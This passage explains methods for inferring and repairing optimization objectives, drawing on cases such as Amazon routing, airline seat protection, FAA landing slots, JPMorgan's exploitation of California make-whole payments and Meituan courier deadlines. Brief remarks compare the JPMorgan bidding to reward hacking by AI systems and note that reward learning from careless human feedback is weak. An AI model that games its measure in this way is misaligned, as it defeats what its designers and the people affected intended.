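| Software's route | 20 | 12 |
| Driver's route | 22 | 4 |

The analyst assumes that the driver minimizes miles + *w* × left turns, where *w* is how many extra miles the driver would go to avoid one left turn. The driver's choice then makes sense only if:

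22 + 4*w* ≤ 20 + 12*w*, so *w* ≥ 0.25

This rules out low values of *w*, the weight on left turns, but can't distinguish 0.25 from 10. *Inverse Optimization* (Ahuja and Orlin, 2001) chooses the remaining value closest to a prior guess. The software gave left turns no weight, so the prior guess is zero and the method gives 0.25.

More choices narrow the range. If the driver later prefers 18 miles with 10 left turns to 21 miles with 4, *w* is at most 0.5. But if on a third day the driver goes 4 miles further to avoid 5 left turns, *w* must be at least 0.8, and no value fits all three choices. The analyst can then pick the value that minimizes the driver's total error, here 0.5, which fits the first two choices but makes the third look 1.5 miles too long. Perhaps roadworks blocked the shorter route that day. According to *Data-driven Inverse Optimization with Imperfect Information* (2015), early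 research mostly looked for an objective that explained a single decision, while later methods fit many decisions at once.

The weight on miles has to stay fixed at 1. Otherwise, both weights could be zero, and then every route would have an objective value of zero and every choice would be optimal.

For a model with many coefficients, Ahuja and Orlin's problem is:

minimize the sum, over all coefficients, of |new coefficient − old coefficient|

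subject to the observed plan being optimal under the new coefficients

They prove that when the original model is a linear program, this one is too, and is therefore easy to solve. The proof uses shadow prices. Suppose the invented shop's manager schedules 70 regular and 30 on-call hours, at stated prices of 20 and 18. For a plan that uses both kinds of hour to be optimal, each must cost exactly the shadow price of an hour of cover, so the two must cost the same. The smallest total change that makes them equal is 2, for example a hidden cost of 2 on each on-call hour.

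The shop's true hidden cost is 5, but the method estimates 2. At 2, every mix of hours costs the same, so a solver could still return the roster of 100 on-call hours. The method finds the smallest correction that makes the manager's roster optimal, which may be much smaller than the correction needed.

### Bowman's average manager

Decades earlier, Edward Bowman had proposed learning from managers' past decisions without inferring an objective at all. In *Consistency and Optimality in Managerial Decision Making* (1963), he fitted simple rules to what managers had done. A rule for a factory might be:

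production = *a* + *b* × expected sales + *c* × current stock

The analyst chooses *a*, *b* and *c* to match past decisions as closely as possible, then uses the rule for the next decision. Bowman thought that experienced managers gave sensible weights to the right facts on average, but that moods and irrelevant events made them erratic. The rule keeps their average behavior and removes the erratic variation. It might even do better than a model with estimated costs, because such a model simplifies the factory and may omit something managers respond to.

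Remus (1974), in *Utilization of an Executive Decision Game to Test Bowman's Managerial Coefficient Theory*, sets out the algebra. If cost rises with the square of the distance from the best decision, then:

average loss = *k* × (bias² + variance)

Bias is how far the manager's average decision lies from the best one, and *k* is a constant. If the best output is 100 and a manager's decisions average 105 with a standard deviation of 20, the loss is *k* × (5² + 20²), or 425*k*. A rule that always gives 105 removes 400*k* of that. If the decisions averaged 130, the bias alone would add 900*k* to the loss, and the rule would remove none of it.

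Bowman supported his theory with cases from ice cream, chocolate, candy and paint plants around Boston. Later tests had more mixed results. In *Extensions of Bowman's Theory on Managerial Decision-Making*, Kunreuther (1969) studied an electronics firm where managers made their initial production plans with little information about future sales. He found that an average rule gave considerably better plans than these. Once managers had reliable information on particular items, their revisions were clearly better than the rule's plans. The car parts buyers had a similar advantage with new products.

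Remus reviews an experiment in which graduate students scheduled production in a simulated factory. The fitted rules outperformed the students and sometimes the supposedly optimal rule, but poor results came from bias as well as variance. He found the same in a business game with 107 undergraduates, where the lower-ranked players were more erratic and more biased. Averaging therefore works well for inconsistent managers but poorly for those who are consistently wrong.

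Bowman's rules also can't account for a new constraint, such as a broken machine, because they copy decisions and contain no objective to optimize under the new conditions.

### The Amazon routing challenge

In 2021 Amazon and MIT offered $175,000 in prizes for software that could put a van's stops in the order an experienced driver would choose. Amazon already gave drivers computed routes, but the drivers often departed from them. In a presentation for contestants, *Amazon Last Mile Routing Research Challenge*, Winkenbach and Merchán (2021) explained that drivers knew about traffic, parking and when customers were likely to be in.

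*2021 Amazon Last Mile Routing Research Challenge* (Merchán, Arora and colleagues, 2022) describes the 6,112 routes that contestants could learn from. Drivers had followed these routes in 2018 around Seattle, Los Angeles, Austin, Chicago and Boston, with an average of 148 stops per route. Amazon rated each route high, medium or low on criteria related to productivity, customer satisfaction and driver experience. It then tested the entries on 3,072 other routes, all rated high. This was a sensible precaution against copying bad routes, although Amazon did not disclose exactly how it rated them.

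The score multiplied two measures of how much a proposed route differed from the driver's, with zero for a perfect match. The first measure compared only the order of the stops. The second counted the changes needed to turn one order into the other and weighted them by the distances between stops, so swapping two neighbouring houses mattered little.

Cook, Held and Helsgaun, who won the last-mile routing challenge, are specialists in conventional optimization. Their page about the contest, *Just Passing Through*, quotes the organizers' hope that artificial intelligence would outperform "traditional, optimization-driven operations research methods". MIT News' *Last-mile routing research challenge awards $175,000 to three winning teams* reports that 45 entries reached the final. The winning score was 0.0248, and the runners-up scored 0.0353. The runners-up also tried machine learning, but their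 report, *Amazon Last-Mile Delivery Trajectory Prediction Using Hierarchical TSP with Customized Cost Matrix* (2023), says that about 6,000 routes were too few for it to beat their shortest-route benchmarks.

A route covered about 20 of Amazon's delivery zones, and the winners noticed that drivers usually finished one zone before starting another. Their paper, *Constrained Local Search for Last-Mile Routing* (2021), shows how the score improved as they added rules. For this comparison, they ran a later version of their program on 1,107 of the highly rated training routes.

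| Rule for ordering the stops | Score |
|---|---|
| Random order | 0.915 |
| Shortest travel time | 0.070 |
| Also finish each zone before starting another | 0.049 |
| Also group zones with similar codes | 0.038 |
| Also visit the zones in each group in code order | 0.028 |
| Also follow the zone order of the most similar past route | 0.020 |

The program looked for a quick route that broke as few of these rules as possible. The team had learned these constraints from the drivers' routes but set the penalties for breaking them by hand. The survey *Inverse Optimization* (Chan, Mahmood and Zhu, 2021) includes inferring constraints as part of the field. *An inverse mixed-integer optimization framework for learning interpretable models* (2026) also found that rules about zones predicted Amazon's routes better than learned travel costs alone.

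A good score showed that a route resembled the driver's, not that it was a good route. The drivers' routes took 12.9% more travel time than the quickest possible ones, and keeping zones together accounts for only 3.5%. The rest may have made parking easier or may have been waste. Some customers had also been promised delivery windows, and the drivers missed 647 of them, judging by the travel times in the data. When Cook and colleagues added the windows to their best set of rules, the score worsened from 0.0199 to 0.0215, so a contestant trying to win had a reason to ignore them.

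Cook and colleagues say they can't tell how much of what the program learned was drivers' behaviour and how much was Amazon's own planning. Amazon had drawn the zones and suggested the routes, but it did not release the suggestions.

The data have since become a standard test for routing research. *Inverse Optimization for Routing Problems* (2023) applied inverse optimization to them. *A Bi-Objective Approach to Last-Mile Delivery Routing Considering Driver Preferences* (2024) criticized the contest for leaving out route cost and proposed weighing cost against drivers' preferences. Amazon Science's *Winning Last Mile Challenge team addresses problem of combining mathematical routes* announced a special journal issue but did not announce a plan to deploy the winning program. The Chinese delivery company Meituan has deployed a learned route objective.

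### Repairing a model with TACIT

Changing weights can't repair every model. Bouscary, Molinaro and colleagues (2026), in *TACIT*, give the example of a factory that makes motors and machines. Each machine needs one motor, but the modeller forgot to say so:

maximize 2 × motors + 5 × machines

subject to 2 × motors + 3 × machines ≤ 10

motors + machines ≤ 4

The model's best plan is three machines and no motors. A planner changes it to two of each. The right repair is a constraint requiring at least as many motors as machines, but raising the value of a motor from 2 to 4 would also make the planner's choice optimal. If the limit in the last line then falls from 4 to 3, the model with the higher motor value again gives three machines and no motors, while the model with the constraint gives two motors and one machine.

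TACIT, a system from researchers at MIT and Microsoft, tries to find repairs of the right kind. It takes an existing model and a set of cases, each with the model's plan and the plan a person preferred, and works in two directions:

- An optimization program looks for a simple inequality that all the preferred plans satisfy and many of the model's plans break. A language model then turns it into a general rule. In one test, the program found that employees 3 and 5 could not both work on day 7, and the language model extended this to every day.
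- The language model proposes a kind of rule and leaves the numbers blank. In another test it suggested that goods travel in batches of a fixed size, and the optimization program worked out that the size was two.

After each change, TACIT also tries adjusting the objective's weights. It keeps a repair if it makes more of the preferred plans both nearly optimal and better than the plans the person rejected.

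Bouscary and colleagues tested TACIT on 38 faulty models of nine types, with 128 cases for learning and 256 new ones for checking. They counted a model as repaired only if its plan was feasible and within 1% of the best value in all 256. These are the results with GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest language model they tried:

| | Language model alone | TACIT |
|---|---|---|
| Repaired in at least one of five runs | 60.5% | 78.9% |
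| Average over the five runs | 46.8% | 64.2% |

The average is the better guide for a firm with a faulty model, because the firm has no correct version to help it choose among five repairs. In tests with a weaker language model, adjusting only the objective repaired 5.3% of the faulty models, compared with 45.3% for the full system. Many of the faults were in constraints or missing variables, which made this a hard test for reweighting, but analysts who can't tell where a fault lies would face the same difficulty.

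The researchers calculated the corrections in these tests from the correct model rather than collecting them from people, so nearly all were optimal. When they substituted plans up to 5% worse than optimal, the average repair rate with the weaker language model fell from 45.3% to 40.5%. This suggests that small errors do limited harm, but real overrides can be much worse. The car parts buyers' overrides reduced profit overall, and TACIT would have treated every one as an improvement.

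TACIT also begins by deleting any constraint that a preferred plan breaks, and it never adds a constraint that would forbid a preferred plan. If a manager once gave someone an illegally short rest between shifts, the system would delete the rule on rest. Anyone using it on real overrides would need to mark legal and safety rules as permanent and discard the plans that break them.

### When accepted plans mislead

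Habits are a problem for all these methods because they are consistent and so look like preferences. Zara's managers cut prices on slow-selling stock, so an analyst fitting an objective to their decisions would probably infer that Zara valued clearing its stock. Software with that objective would repeat the price cuts that Zara introduced its tool to prevent. A manager's own interests can enter the objective in the same way. If Amazon's warehouse managers keep spare workers to protect their own area's figures, the fitted objective will put a value on them.

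Acceptance may also be very weak evidence that a plan was good. If a manager approves every roster without reading it, the existing objective will look perfect in the record. Learning an AI system's reward from human feedback carries a similar risk if the people giving the feedback don't look closely at what they are judging.

If the model omits a constraint, inverse optimization can attribute the constraint's effect to a preference. For example, the shop's manager may have scheduled 30 on-call hours because only 30 were available. Inverse optimization would explain the roster by a hidden cost of 2, and the resulting model would show no gain from finding more on-call staff, although the manager would have used them at once. Inverse optimization also can't separate the effects of features that always occur together. If every route with fewer left turns also avoids a busy junction, past routes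 can't show which of the two the driver cares about, however many there are.

An analyst can settle such questions with a well-chosen new case, but not with more records of the same kind. An analyst unsure how to repair the factory model could ask the planner what to make when the limit is 3. If a driver's weight on left turns lies between 0.25 and 0.5, the analyst could ask the driver to choose between two routes, one 3 miles longer than the other but with 8 fewer left turns. Either answer would halve the range, because the routes are equally good at a weight of 0.375, the midpoint.

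The answers would still describe the driver's preferences, which may differ from what is good for the firm or its customers. Checking whether they differ requires a trial that measures results, as Alibaba's trial measured packing time.

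## When people respond to the prices and rules

People's choices depend on their options, and a new objective often changes those options. A passenger who paid 400 for a flight last month may pay 150 this month because the airline has put more cheap seats on sale, and couriers may ride faster when software shortens their deadlines. Methods that learn from past choices assume that people will go on choosing in the same way, so an objective can fit every past record and still fail once decisions based on it change how people behave.

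### Littlewood's rule

Airlines sell similar seats on the same flight at different fares. Bargain hunters tend to book early and business travellers late, so an airline that sells every seat cheaply has none left for people who would pay more. In 1972 K. Littlewood of the British airline BOAC proposed a rule for deciding how many seats to hold back for these later customers. Dai, Ding and colleagues (2014) write in *Choice Based Revenue Management for Parallel Flights* that the rule has been at the core of airlines' booking software for many years. Littlewood also urged airlines to maximize revenue instead of the share of seats filled, then a radical change of objective.

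The rule is to sell a seat at the low fare only if:

low fare ≥ high fare × chance of selling that seat at the high fare

With fares of 400 and 150, the two sides are equal when the chance of selling a protected seat at the high fare is 150 ÷ 400, or 0.375. The airline therefore protects seats for high-fare customers until the chance of selling one more at that fare falls to 0.375. The bakery's service-level formula gives the same answer, since it says the protected seats should meet all high-fare demand on 62.5% of flights.

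Suppose the airline expects high-fare demand to be normally distributed with a mean of 60 seats and a standard deviation of 25. The chance of selling one more seat at the high fare falls to 0.375 at about 68 seats, so the airline protects 68 seats for high-fare passengers.

### How the forecast spirals down

Littlewood's rule gives the right answer if high-fare and low-fare customers are separate groups and the low-fare customers all book first. In practice, many people who would pay the high fare will buy the low fare when it is available.

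Suppose a plane has 100 seats and 120 people want to fly. Sixty of them will pay no more than 150. The other 60 would pay 400 but prefer to pay 150, and the two groups book in mixed order. The airline correctly forecasts that 60 people would pay 400, adds a margin of 8, and protects 68 seats for the high fare. It sells the other 32 at 150. Half of those go to people who would have paid 400, which leaves 44 to buy at the high fare. The airline uses 44 as its forecast for the next flight, adds 8 again, and protects 52 seats.

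| Flight | Forecast high-fare demand | Seats protected | Sold at 150 | Sold at 400 | Revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 60 | 68 | 32 | 44 | 22,400 |
| Second | 44 | 52 | 48 | 36 | 21,600 |
| Third | 36 | 44 | 56 | 32 | 21,200 |
| Eventually | 28 | 36 | 64 | 28 | 20,800 |

The airline would earn the most, 24,000, by selling no cheap seats. Each cheap seat brings in 150, but half the time it goes to someone who would have paid 400, so the airline loses an average of 200 in high-fare sales for each one it sells.

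The usual warning signs don't appear. The forecast is 16 too high for the first flight, 8 for the second and 4 for the third, and eventually it is exactly right. The planes also get fuller, with 92 passengers instead of 76. Correcting the sales records for customers turned away, as airlines often do, would not help because the high-fare seats never sell out.

*Models of the Spiral-Down Effect in Revenue Management* (Cooper, Homem-de-Mello and Kleywegt, 2006) analysed how wrong assumptions about customers can make high-fare sales, protection levels and revenue fall. An earlier paper with the same title (Kleywegt, Cooper and Homem-de-Mello, 2004) simulated a 100-seat plane with fares of 1 and 0.7. The first 50 or so customers would buy only the low fare, the next 50 or so would take either, and the last 50 or so would buy only the high fare. The best policy protected 95 seats for the high fare.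 An airline that wrongly assumed there were only two separate groups, and never updated its forecast, would have protected 70.

As the simulated airline kept updating its forecast from high-fare sales, a moderate error grew until the protection level approached zero, the worst possible value. Nearly every seat then sold at the low fare, and most customers who would have bought only a high-fare ticket found the plane full. The simulation ran for 2,000 flights, and an actual airline would probably intervene sooner, but it would have to look at revenue as well as the accuracy of its forecasts.

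### Modelling what customers would choose

One remedy is to forecast how customers would choose among the fares on offer, instead of forecasting a fixed demand for each fare. Vulcano, van Ryzin and Chaar (2010), in *Choice-Based Revenue Management*, used a common model of this kind, which gives each option a weight based on such things as its price and arrival time. Then:

chance of choosing an option = its weight ÷ (1 + total weight of all options on offer)

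Buying nothing from this airline has a weight of 1. Suppose the high fare also has a weight of 1 and the low fare a weight of 4.

| Fares on offer | Chance of buying at 400 | Chance of buying at 150 | Average revenue per customer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 17% | 67% | 167 |
| High fare only | 50% | 0 | 200 |

An airline that used this model would not mistake weak high-fare sales for weak demand when cheap seats were on sale. The weights are hard to estimate because airlines record bookings but not the people who looked and bought nothing. Vulcano and his colleagues estimated how many such people there probably were, fitted the weights, used them to improve the first estimate, and repeated the process.

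Researchers tested a method that accounts for customers' choices on a major American airline's flights between New York and Florida. In simulations, it raised average revenue by 1.4% to 5.3%, depending on the market, though in some cases the range of uncertainty included zero. The larger gains persisted when the estimates were off by about 25%.

Dai and colleagues worked with an airline on a busy route with about 30 flights a day, and the airline put versions of their models into its booking system. They point out that booking data can be misleading. Suppose half of the travellers can fly only in the morning, when fares are high, and the other half only in the afternoon, when fares are low. Each buys the cheapest flight they can use. If a model assumes that everyone considered every flight, its estimates will suggest that half of the travellers don't much mind paying more.

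The researchers built more complicated models to avoid this error, and these gave higher estimates of customers' sensitivity to price. But in simulations, setting prices with the simplest model earned the most revenue, even when the simulated customers behaved as the complicated models predicted.

Both studies report gains from simulations in which customers followed the researchers' own models, so an experiment on actual flights would be more convincing. The invented airline, which has settled at 36 protected seats, could protect 56 on randomly chosen flights. Its old model predicts that high-fare sales will stay at 28 and that it will lose 3,000 a flight from selling 20 fewer cheap seats. In fact, high-fare sales rise to 38, and revenue rises by 1,000 a flight. If sales vary from flight to flight with a standard deviation of 25, the rule of thumb used earlier for testing overrides gives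 16 × (25 ÷ 10)² = 100 flights at each protection level, which a large airline could run in days.

### Landing slots at American airports

Passengers who buy cheap seats are not trying to change the airline's forecast, but a firm that knows how a rule uses its reports may choose what to report accordingly.

When bad weather reduces the number of planes an airport can land, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) gives each incoming flight a later landing slot and holds it on the ground before departure. Waiting on the ground is cheaper and safer than circling. In the 1990s the FAA assigned slots with a procedure called Grover Jack, which ordered flights by their most recent estimated arrival times.

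An airline that reported a mechanical delay lost its place in the landing queue, which airlines called the double penalty. Butler (1998), in *Optimization Model with Fairness Objective for Air Traffic Management*, gives an example in which an airport can land only six planes an hour. A flight due at 7:00 has a mechanical problem that will make it 30 minutes late. Once its airline reports this, the flight moves behind planes due before 7:30 and gets a slot at 8:10.

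Reporting a cancellation could also help an airline's competitors more than the airline itself. In another of Butler's examples, Airline A cancels a flight and the flights behind it move up. Airline A's remaining flights save a total of 10 minutes, while Airline B's save 20. But if airlines didn't report cancellations, the FAA might reserve slots for planes that were not coming. *Collaborative Decision Making in Air Traffic Management* (Ball, Hoffman and colleagues, 2000) describes the disincentives to report as unintentional.

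The FAA and the airlines agreed on two new procedures and began using them at San Francisco and Newark in January 1998. The first, ration-by-schedule, orders flights by their original scheduled arrival times, so an airline can't lose its slots because of what it reports later. The airline can then cancel flights or swap them among its slots. The second, compression, fills slots that their owners can't use. Each slot is offered first to the same airline's other flights and then to competitors' flights. If a competitor's flight moves up, the original owner gets the slot that flight vacated.

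Applying the new procedures to Butler's example of a mechanical delay gives Airline A these landing times:

| Airline A's flight | Scheduled arrival | Old rule | New rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flight 1, with the mechanical problem | 7:00 | 8:10 | 8:00 |
| Flight 2 | 7:00 | 7:00 | 7:00 |
| Flight 7 | 7:10 | 7:50 | 7:10 |

Flight 1 can't use its 7:00 slot, so Flight 2 takes it. Flight 7 takes Flight 2's 7:10 slot, and Flight 1 takes Flight 7's 8:00 slot. The airline loses much less by truthfully reporting that Flight 1 can't use the 7:00 slot.

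*Optimization and Mediated Bartering Models for Ground Delay Programs* (Ball, Hoffman and Vossen, 2002) shows that if delay to every flight has some cost, all the plans that minimize the total cost fill the same slots and have the same total delay. Under the new rules, the FAA could therefore decide who got which slot in a way that rewarded honest reports, without increasing total delay. Minimizing delay more exactly under the old rule would not have helped if the arrival times were out of date.

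Ball, Hoffman and colleagues (2000) measured the effects in *Assessing the Benefits of Collaborative Decision Making in Air Traffic Management*. At one of the two airports, the FAA learned of cancellations an average of 48 minutes before scheduled departure. Without the airlines' own messages, it would have learned of them an average of 77 minutes later, 29 minutes after scheduled departure. Part of this gain must come from a new data link, because airlines previously had to telephone or report a substitution. The study can't separate the effect of the link from that of the new rules.

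Departure forecasts improved too. Between January 1998 and June 1999, the average error on days with ground delays fell from 28.8 to 26.0 minutes at San Francisco and from 25.5 to 22.3 minutes at Newark. The improvement began before the new rules took effect, although airlines were already sending better data by then.

By July 1999, traffic managers had used compression in 539 ground delay programs at 21 airports. It reduced planned delay by an average of 12.7%, or nearly 3.2 million minutes. Airlines could have saved about half of this by swapping their own flights, as they had before. At $25 a minute, the other half was worth about $40 million. These savings are in planned ground delay, and longer waits in the air may have cancelled some of them. A measure of how closely landings at San Francisco followed the FAA's plan rose only from 92.3% to 92.8%. The evidence that airlines gave better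 information is therefore stronger than the evidence that passengers arrived sooner.

### California's make-whole payments

California's grid operator, California ISO, buys electricity through an auction the day before it is needed. Its software looks for the cheapest combination of power plants. A plant submits one price for running at its lowest reliable output and another for each megawatt-hour above that.

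Starting a power plant is expensive, and the market price may be too low to cover the cost. The operator therefore guaranteed that any plant it selected would receive at least the price it had bid. If a plant bid $50 a megawatt-hour and the market price was $30, the operator paid the $20 difference as a make-whole payment. For its lowest level of output, a plant could bid up to twice its estimated cost, and the guarantee covered that bid.

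In September 2010, an energy subsidiary of the bank JPMorgan began using this rule to make money from two old gas-fired units at Huntington Beach. *Order Approving Stipulation and Consent Agreement* (2013), from the US Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), describes the method. Running the units cost about $45 a megawatt-hour, while market prices averaged $30 to $35, so the grid operator had rarely selected them. JPMorgan bid about $90 for the minimum output, the highest bid allowed, and −$30 for everything above it, the lowest allowed. The negative bid was an offer to pay the grid operator to take the extra power.

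| One hour's output | Megawatt-hours | Bid per megawatt-hour | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to the minimum | 91 | $90 | $8,190 |
| Above the minimum | 134 | −$30 | −$4,020 |
| Whole unit | 225 | about $19 on average | $4,170 |

The unit's average price of $19 looked low, so the software often selected it. The next day JPMorgan offered to buy back the power above the minimum for slightly more than the expected market price. The software usually accepted and cut the unit to its minimum output, so the unit never generated the cheap power it had been selected to provide.

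The payment formula made this even more profitable. It included a factor for the share of promised power above the minimum that a unit had delivered. When that factor was zero, negative bids that would otherwise have reduced the payment had little effect. JPMorgan also received market revenue for the same electricity on top of its full $90 bid.

On 22 September 2010, one unit earned $71,962 at market prices but had $106,567 in gas and other running costs, a loss of $34,605. A make-whole payment of $159,987 turned this into a profit of $125,382. Over six months the two units lost $7.6 million at market prices and received $34.6 million in make-whole payments, leaving a profit of $27 million before rent.

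The software had chosen the cheapest bids, as its objective required, but those bids no longer reflected what the electricity would cost. In this respect the scheme resembles reward hacking, in which an AI system scores well on a measure without doing what its designers intended.

### One rule change after another

FERC investigated twelve bidding strategies in California and the Midwest, and JPMorgan began ten of them after the investigation had started. One strategy worked because California's software planned each day separately. JPMorgan bid −$30 for the last hours of one day, so the software selected its plants. It then bid $999 for the first two hours of the next day, when the market price was about $12. A power plant can't stop instantly, so the software had to keep buying while the plant slowed down.

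In 2011 and 2012, the grid operators asked for five urgent rule changes in response to JPMorgan's bids, and FERC approved them all. Dantzig had the same problem when he capped bran in his diet and the computer's next solution used molasses instead, but JPMorgan was deliberately looking for the next loophole. FERC also had a general ban on market manipulation because it had concluded that "no list of prohibited activities could be all-inclusive."

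JPMorgan agreed in July 2013 to pay a $285 million penalty and give up $125 million in alleged unjust profits. It admitted the facts in the settlement but neither admitted nor denied breaking the rules. California ISO's *ISO declares FERC-ordered settlement with JPMorgan vindication for California ratepayers* (2013) says that the operator's own market monitors detected the bids and that $124 million would go back to California's electricity customers. The operator also found a flaw in its payment formula in 2011, corrected it and recalculated earlier payments. Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Grants CAISO's Request for Declaratory Order* (2013) put the expected reimbursement from the recalculation at $52 million.

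### Looking for loopholes

A market monitor can look for this kind of bidding by calculating each plant's profit with and without the special payment. The Huntington Beach units lost money without it and made a large profit with it. That alone doesn't prove abuse, because the payment exists to help plants that would otherwise lose money. A bid that makes sense only because of the payment formula is stronger evidence, such as offering to pay someone to take power and then buying the power back. An airport authority could check whether airlines report delays later when an early report would mean losing a slot.

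It is better to find such loopholes before a rule takes effect. Airline staff and FAA traffic managers tried out the new slot rules in extensive war games, in which people who knew the business could look for ways to benefit. An analyst can also turn optimization against the rule:

maximize payments to one bidder − that bidder's costs

subject to the bids that the rule allows

In California's market, a search for the most profitable bids might well have combined the highest allowed bid for minimum output with the lowest allowed bid for the rest. The search has to include the bidder's later moves, because JPMorgan's first strategy depended on buying the power back the next day.

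Changing the model that selects bids may not be enough to close a profitable loophole. One day in February 2011, JPMorgan tried alternating low and high bids from hour to hour in the Midwest. The software still selected its plants, but the grid operator's system blocked make-whole payments for the hours when the plants were ramping up or down. JPMorgan lost $139,000 that day.

People can also catch problems that the rules don't prevent. In October 2010, JPMorgan changed the bids for a plant in Michigan after the Midwest's grid operator had already selected it to run at the end of the month. It raised the plant's minimum running time from 4 hours to 20 and its price for most of the next day from $80 to $1,000. The automated system would have paid about $2.5 million for electricity that took $123,000 worth of gas to produce, but one of the operator's employees overrode it.

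Abolishing make-whole payments would have closed these loopholes too, but honest owners would then have risked a loss each time the operator told them to start a plant. They might have raised their bids or kept their plants out of the market.

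## Correcting an objective after launch: food delivery at Meituan

Meituan, the largest food delivery company in China, has been rewriting its rules since 2020 because couriers were breaking traffic laws to meet its deadlines. The couriers, also called riders, carry meals on electric scooters and earn most of their money from a fee per order. By 2022 they were delivering about 60 million orders a day.

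### A decision every 30 seconds

Liang, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Meituan’s Real-Time Intelligent Dispatching Algorithms Build the World’s Largest Minute-Level Delivery Network*, explain how the company chooses a courier for each order. Twenty of the 23 researchers worked for Meituan. Every 30 seconds, the software gathers a city's new orders and works through three steps:

- It predicts the route each available courier would follow with a new order added.
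- It scores each match between a courier and an order. The time score measures how late the order would arrive, and the distance score measures how much further the courier would have to travel.
- It searches for the set of matches with the best scores across the whole city.

The search has to finish within 10 seconds, before the couriers have moved too far for the plan to work. At lunchtime one courier may carry five orders, and the score for a group of orders isn't the sum of their individual scores, because two meals from the same street take little more riding than one. The software therefore assigns the orders in several rounds instead of comparing every possible grouping.

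The scores also need weights. A fixed set would suit only part of the day, since couriers carry far more orders at noon than in the middle of the afternoon. Meituan sets a target for each aim from past results for that city and time of day, plus an offset that managers can adjust. It then updates the weights after each round:

gap = target − latest value, or zero if the latest value meets the target

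new weight = *γ* × gap + (1 − *γ*) × old weight

Here *γ* is a number between 0 and 1 that controls how fast the weights change. Suppose *γ* is 0.2, the weight on punctuality is 0.05, and punctuality scores 0.85 against a target of 0.95. The gap is 0.10, so the new weight is 0.06. If the gap persists, the weight climbs towards 0.10. Once punctuality meets its target, the weight shrinks by a fifth in each round. (The formula treats higher values as better, although the paper's appendix writes the assignment as a minimization, so a sign has to change somewhere between the two.)

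Like goal programming, this method starts from targets, but nobody has to guess the weights. Managers still make the same judgement when they choose the offsets, because a larger offset widens the gap and raises the weight. The targets are also based on past results, however couriers achieved them. If couriers were punctual last month partly because they ran red lights, the new target is still that month's punctuality plus an offset.

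### Slow kitchens and learned routes

A slow kitchen can make a courier late for every later delivery on the trip. The software therefore simulates many possible cooking times for each match and blends two results:

match score = (1 − *α*) × average score + *α* × worst-case score

The average covers all the simulations, and the worst-case score averages only the worst few. One sentence in the paper swaps the two labels, but the calculation method and the list of symbols support this version. Suppose one courier would be 3 minutes late in every simulation, while another would be on time in nine out of ten and 20 minutes late in the tenth. The second courier has the better average, 2 minutes, and gets the order if *α* is zero. If *α* is 0.5, the second courier's blended lateness is 11 minutes, and the first gets the order. The software resets *α* every 30 minutes and tends to set it higher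 at lunchtime and in extreme weather.

This protects against a wrong number, in this case the cooking time. The simulations that Liang and colleagues describe vary only that number, so their worst case is a very late meal and cannot include an injury to a courier.

Meituan tested both methods against its existing software for at least two weeks in each city.

| Method | Cities | Share of orders on time | Average travel distance |
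|---|---|---|---|
| Changing weights | 5 | up 0.33 percentage points | down 0.92% |
| Blending average and worst case | 9 | up 0.27 percentage points | down 1.20% |

In a third experiment, in ten cities, Meituan moved some orders to a new courier when the original courier ran into trouble. This cut the delivery time of those orders by more than a minute on average.

Predicting a courier's route requires an objective for the route itself. Meituan originally wrote one by hand, using distance and lateness, but couriers often went another way. It now learns the objective from their past routes, a form of inverse optimization. Each route has a cost, which is a weighted sum of features describing its distance, time, complexity and fit with the courier's habits. Then:

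chance of choosing a route = e^(−cost of that route) ÷ sum of e^(−cost) over all candidate routes

If two routes have costs of 1 and 2, the model predicts that couriers will take the first 73% of the time. Training adjusts the weights to make the routes couriers took as likely as possible.

This is a sensible way to predict what couriers will do. But if couriers often take a short, quick route that goes the wrong way down a street, the model will learn to expect it. Liang and colleagues describe no step for removing such routes. The software also learns from experienced couriers which orders to group together, and some of their groupings may work only at illegal speeds.

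### Meituan's figures

Liang and colleagues report that between 2019 and 2022 average delivery time fell by 20.96% and the distance travelled per order by 23.77%, from about 2 kilometres to 1.5. The number of orders a full-time courier delivered each day more than doubled. They credit the system with saving about $230 million a year in costs "associated with payments to couriers", which comes to roughly one cent an order.

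The tests are better evidence of the software's effect than these totals, because daily orders doubled over the same three years, and trips get shorter under almost any method when more customers order from the same streets. In the tests, each method cut distance by only about 1%, although the system had many other parts. The paper gives no figures for accidents or for couriers' earnings per hour.

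### Deadlines and traffic violations

On 8 September 2020, the Chinese magazine *Renwu* published "Delivery Riders, Trapped in the System", an investigation that Chuang (2020) translated into English. The reporters had spent six months on the story and interviewed about 30 riders. A former manager of a Meituan delivery station recalled that the time limit for a three-kilometre delivery was an hour in 2016, 45 minutes in 2017 and 38 minutes in 2018. The limit included time for cooking and waiting for lifts. If a freelance rider was even a minute late, Meituan halved the fee.

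Riders described breaking traffic laws to keep up. One in Shanghai rode against the traffic on almost every order and thought it saved five minutes each time. Another estimated that obeying every traffic law would halve the number of orders he could deliver. Meituan's navigation sometimes sent riders the wrong way along a road, and a video blogger who took the job for a few days found that it gave her walking directions.

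Caixin's *Driven by Algorithms, Food Giants’ Delivery Riders Win Small Reprieve* (2020) describes the resulting cycle in which riders raced to meet a deadline and the system then shortened it. Suppose a trip takes 20 minutes at a legal speed, but riders finish in 16 by running red lights. If the system sets the next deadline by adding two minutes to the recorded time, it will allow 18 minutes, and a rider who stops at the lights will be late. As with the airline that misread its own sales, the forecast looks accurate because people have adjusted to it.

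The dispatch software had one limit that protected riders, a maximum of 12 orders each at the former manager's station. In heavy rain, however, station managers could exceed the limit by assigning orders by hand, and the former manager said riders could end up with as many as 26. Stations had targets for lateness and risked closure if they ranked in the bottom tenth of their region, so the managers' power to override the software made riders' work more dangerous.

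Police in Shanghai counted 325 accidents involving food and parcel couriers in the first half of 2019, which killed five people and injured 324. Sun Ping, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences who had contacted nearly a hundred riders, told *Renwu* that shrinking deadlines were the most important cause. The police count can't confirm this, because it doesn't show how many trips couriers made or how many accidents they would have had if deadlines hadn't shrunk. The riders' descriptions of why they broke the law are more persuasive.

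### Longer deadlines

The day after the article appeared, Meituan apologized and promised riders eight more minutes per delivery, with further extensions in dangerous weather. Its rival Ele.me, owned by Alibaba, let customers offer an extra five or ten minutes, and critics complained that this passed the responsibility to the public.

A longer deadline may not make a trip less hurried, because the dispatch model can use the extra time to add another order. Suppose a rider has a 27-minute trip and a 30-minute deadline, and one more order would add seven minutes. The software normally won't add it, because the rider would be late. With a 38-minute deadline, the extra order fits, and the rider has four minutes to spare instead of the eleven they would have had without it. A limit on orders per trip would prevent this.

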